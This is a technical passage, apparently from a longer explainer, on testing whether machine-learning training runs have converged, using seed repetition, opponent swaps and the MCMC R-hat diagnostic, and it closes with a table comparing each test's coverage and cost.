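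Before the test begins, developers should fix its length, learning-rate schedule, measures and the smallest gain that counts, and decide what happens if the run fails. Suppose they allow up to three attempts and report only that the run eventually passed. If the attempts are independent, an unconverged run in the worked example would pass 49% of the time, up from 20% with one attempt. A converged run would almost always pass, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 2, and the final confidence falls from 90% to 81%.

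### Restarting from several seeds

Developers can check how much a run's result depends on chance by repeating it with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. If the runs end at clearly different losses, at least some of them have not reached the best result this training can give. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds for each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but the extra runs included outliers.

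Training with several seeds can still miss a better solution. If one run in ten would find it, five runs will all miss it 59% of the time, and a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. Repeating only the debate phase would take less compute than repeating all of training, but every run would start from the same pretrained model and could miss the same solutions.

Runs with similar losses can behave differently, so developers should also compare the models' predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained from five seeds. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models became much more alike because they were all learning how common each word is and largely ignoring context. They then grew apart until about step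 2,000, even though their loss kept falling.

After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ones ended training about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words, the models finished further apart than they had started. Agreement between seeds at step 256 was therefore a sign that the models had all learned the same simple thing, with most of their learning still ahead.

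With two-player training, developers can also swap opponents between seeds. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and these stay the same if Alice from one equilibrium plays Bob from another. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors one seed produces two players that always choose rock, and another produces two that always choose paper. Each pair draws every game, but after a swap one player always wins, so neither pair was at equilibrium. This check needs no further training, but it would not detect the problem if every seed had produced players that always choose rock.

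### Comparing variation within and between runs

Users of MCMC face a similar problem, because a chain can look stable while it explores only part of the distribution. Their most common check runs several chains and compares how much they vary individually with how much they differ from each other. For M chains of N draws each:

B = N/(M − 1) × the sum of (chain mean − overall mean)² over the chains

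W = the average variance within a chain

R-hat = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + B/N) / W )

If the chains all cover the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. Suppose four chains each have 1,000 draws and a variance of 1. If three have a mean of 0 and the fourth has a mean of 1, the between-chain variance B is 250 and R-hat is 1.12. If the fourth chain's mean is 0.2 instead, R-hat is only 1.004.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains from widely varied starting points. They split each chain in half, so that a steady drift shows up as a difference between the halves, and accept only R-hat values below 1.01.

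The older threshold for R-hat was 1.1, on the reasoning that running the chains longer would then add little precision. This resembles inferring convergence from diminishing returns, and it can fail in a similar way. The chains may all move towards the centre of the distribution before spreading out again, so R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before they converge. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) calculates that, with a threshold of 1.1, each chain may contain only as much information as about five independent draws. It also gives an example in which R-hat is 1.0053 but the estimated distribution is far from the true one.

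The most serious failure occurs when every chain misses the same region. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes three chains sampling from a distribution with separate peaks. The problem showed up in R-hat when the chains found different peaks, but when they all found the same one, R-hat fell below the usual thresholds and the failure went undetected. If there were two peaks and each chain were equally likely to find either, all three would find the same one a quarter of the time.

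Chains can agree about one region while all missing another, so their agreement can't prove convergence. In *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022), Moins, Arbel and colleagues developed a version of R-hat that checks different parts of the distribution separately and detects some failures that other versions miss. They still call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

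Researchers have also applied R-hat to neural networks, using MCMC to sample many settings of the weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), the chains' predictions agreed much better than their weights, some of which had very large R-hat values. This is another reason to compare behaviour or reward rather than weights. But disagreement between chains doesn't always mean failure. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found large differences between the predictions of chains in a network whose overall probabilities were well calibrated.

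For ordinary training, a developer could calculate R-hat from the losses late in several runs at a constant learning rate, but runs that are still improving slowly could pass the test. Suppose four runs with different seeds follow the power-law example between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and single loss readings have a standard deviation of 0.05. Splitting each run in half gives an R-hat of about 1.007, which is below the strict threshold even though the loss still has 0.316 to fall. MCMC theory usually guarantees that a chain will eventually reach its target, but neural network training has no comparable guarantee.

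### What each test can rule out

The tests below differ widely in how much compute they take, and each can rule out only some of the ways a run might not have converged.

| Test | What a good result can rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting several curves to the loss | A loss that is clearly still falling | Almost nothing |
| Learning-rate decay test | Progress hidden by noise | Two short decays and the training between them |
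| Measuring the gradient and curvature | A steep slope, or strong downward curvature in the directions checked | Gradients from a very large sample, and many Hessian multiplications |
| Perturbation test | Many nearby directions that lower the loss | One evaluation per perturbation |
| Success rates for each problem | An average that hides problems the model always fails | Many attempts per problem |
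| Restoring variety and continuing | A plateau caused by lost exploration | Further reinforcement learning |
| Exploration guarantee | Large rewards from untried strategies | Unknown, since no reliable method exists |
| Matches between checkpoints | Players that are still improving together | Many games, but no training |
| Best-response test | Weaknesses that the attacker can learn to exploit | Training an attacker against each player |
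| Spot check | Common and obvious faults | A few minutes of reading |
| Larger sample with no failures | Recognisable failures at a rate above about 3/n, for n outputs | Expert time for every output |
| Continuation test | Gains that the same training would reach within the test | Often as much as the original run |
| Several seeds | A result that depends heavily on chance | One full run per seed |
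| R-hat across runs | Runs that have settled at clearly different levels | Little beyond the repeated runs |
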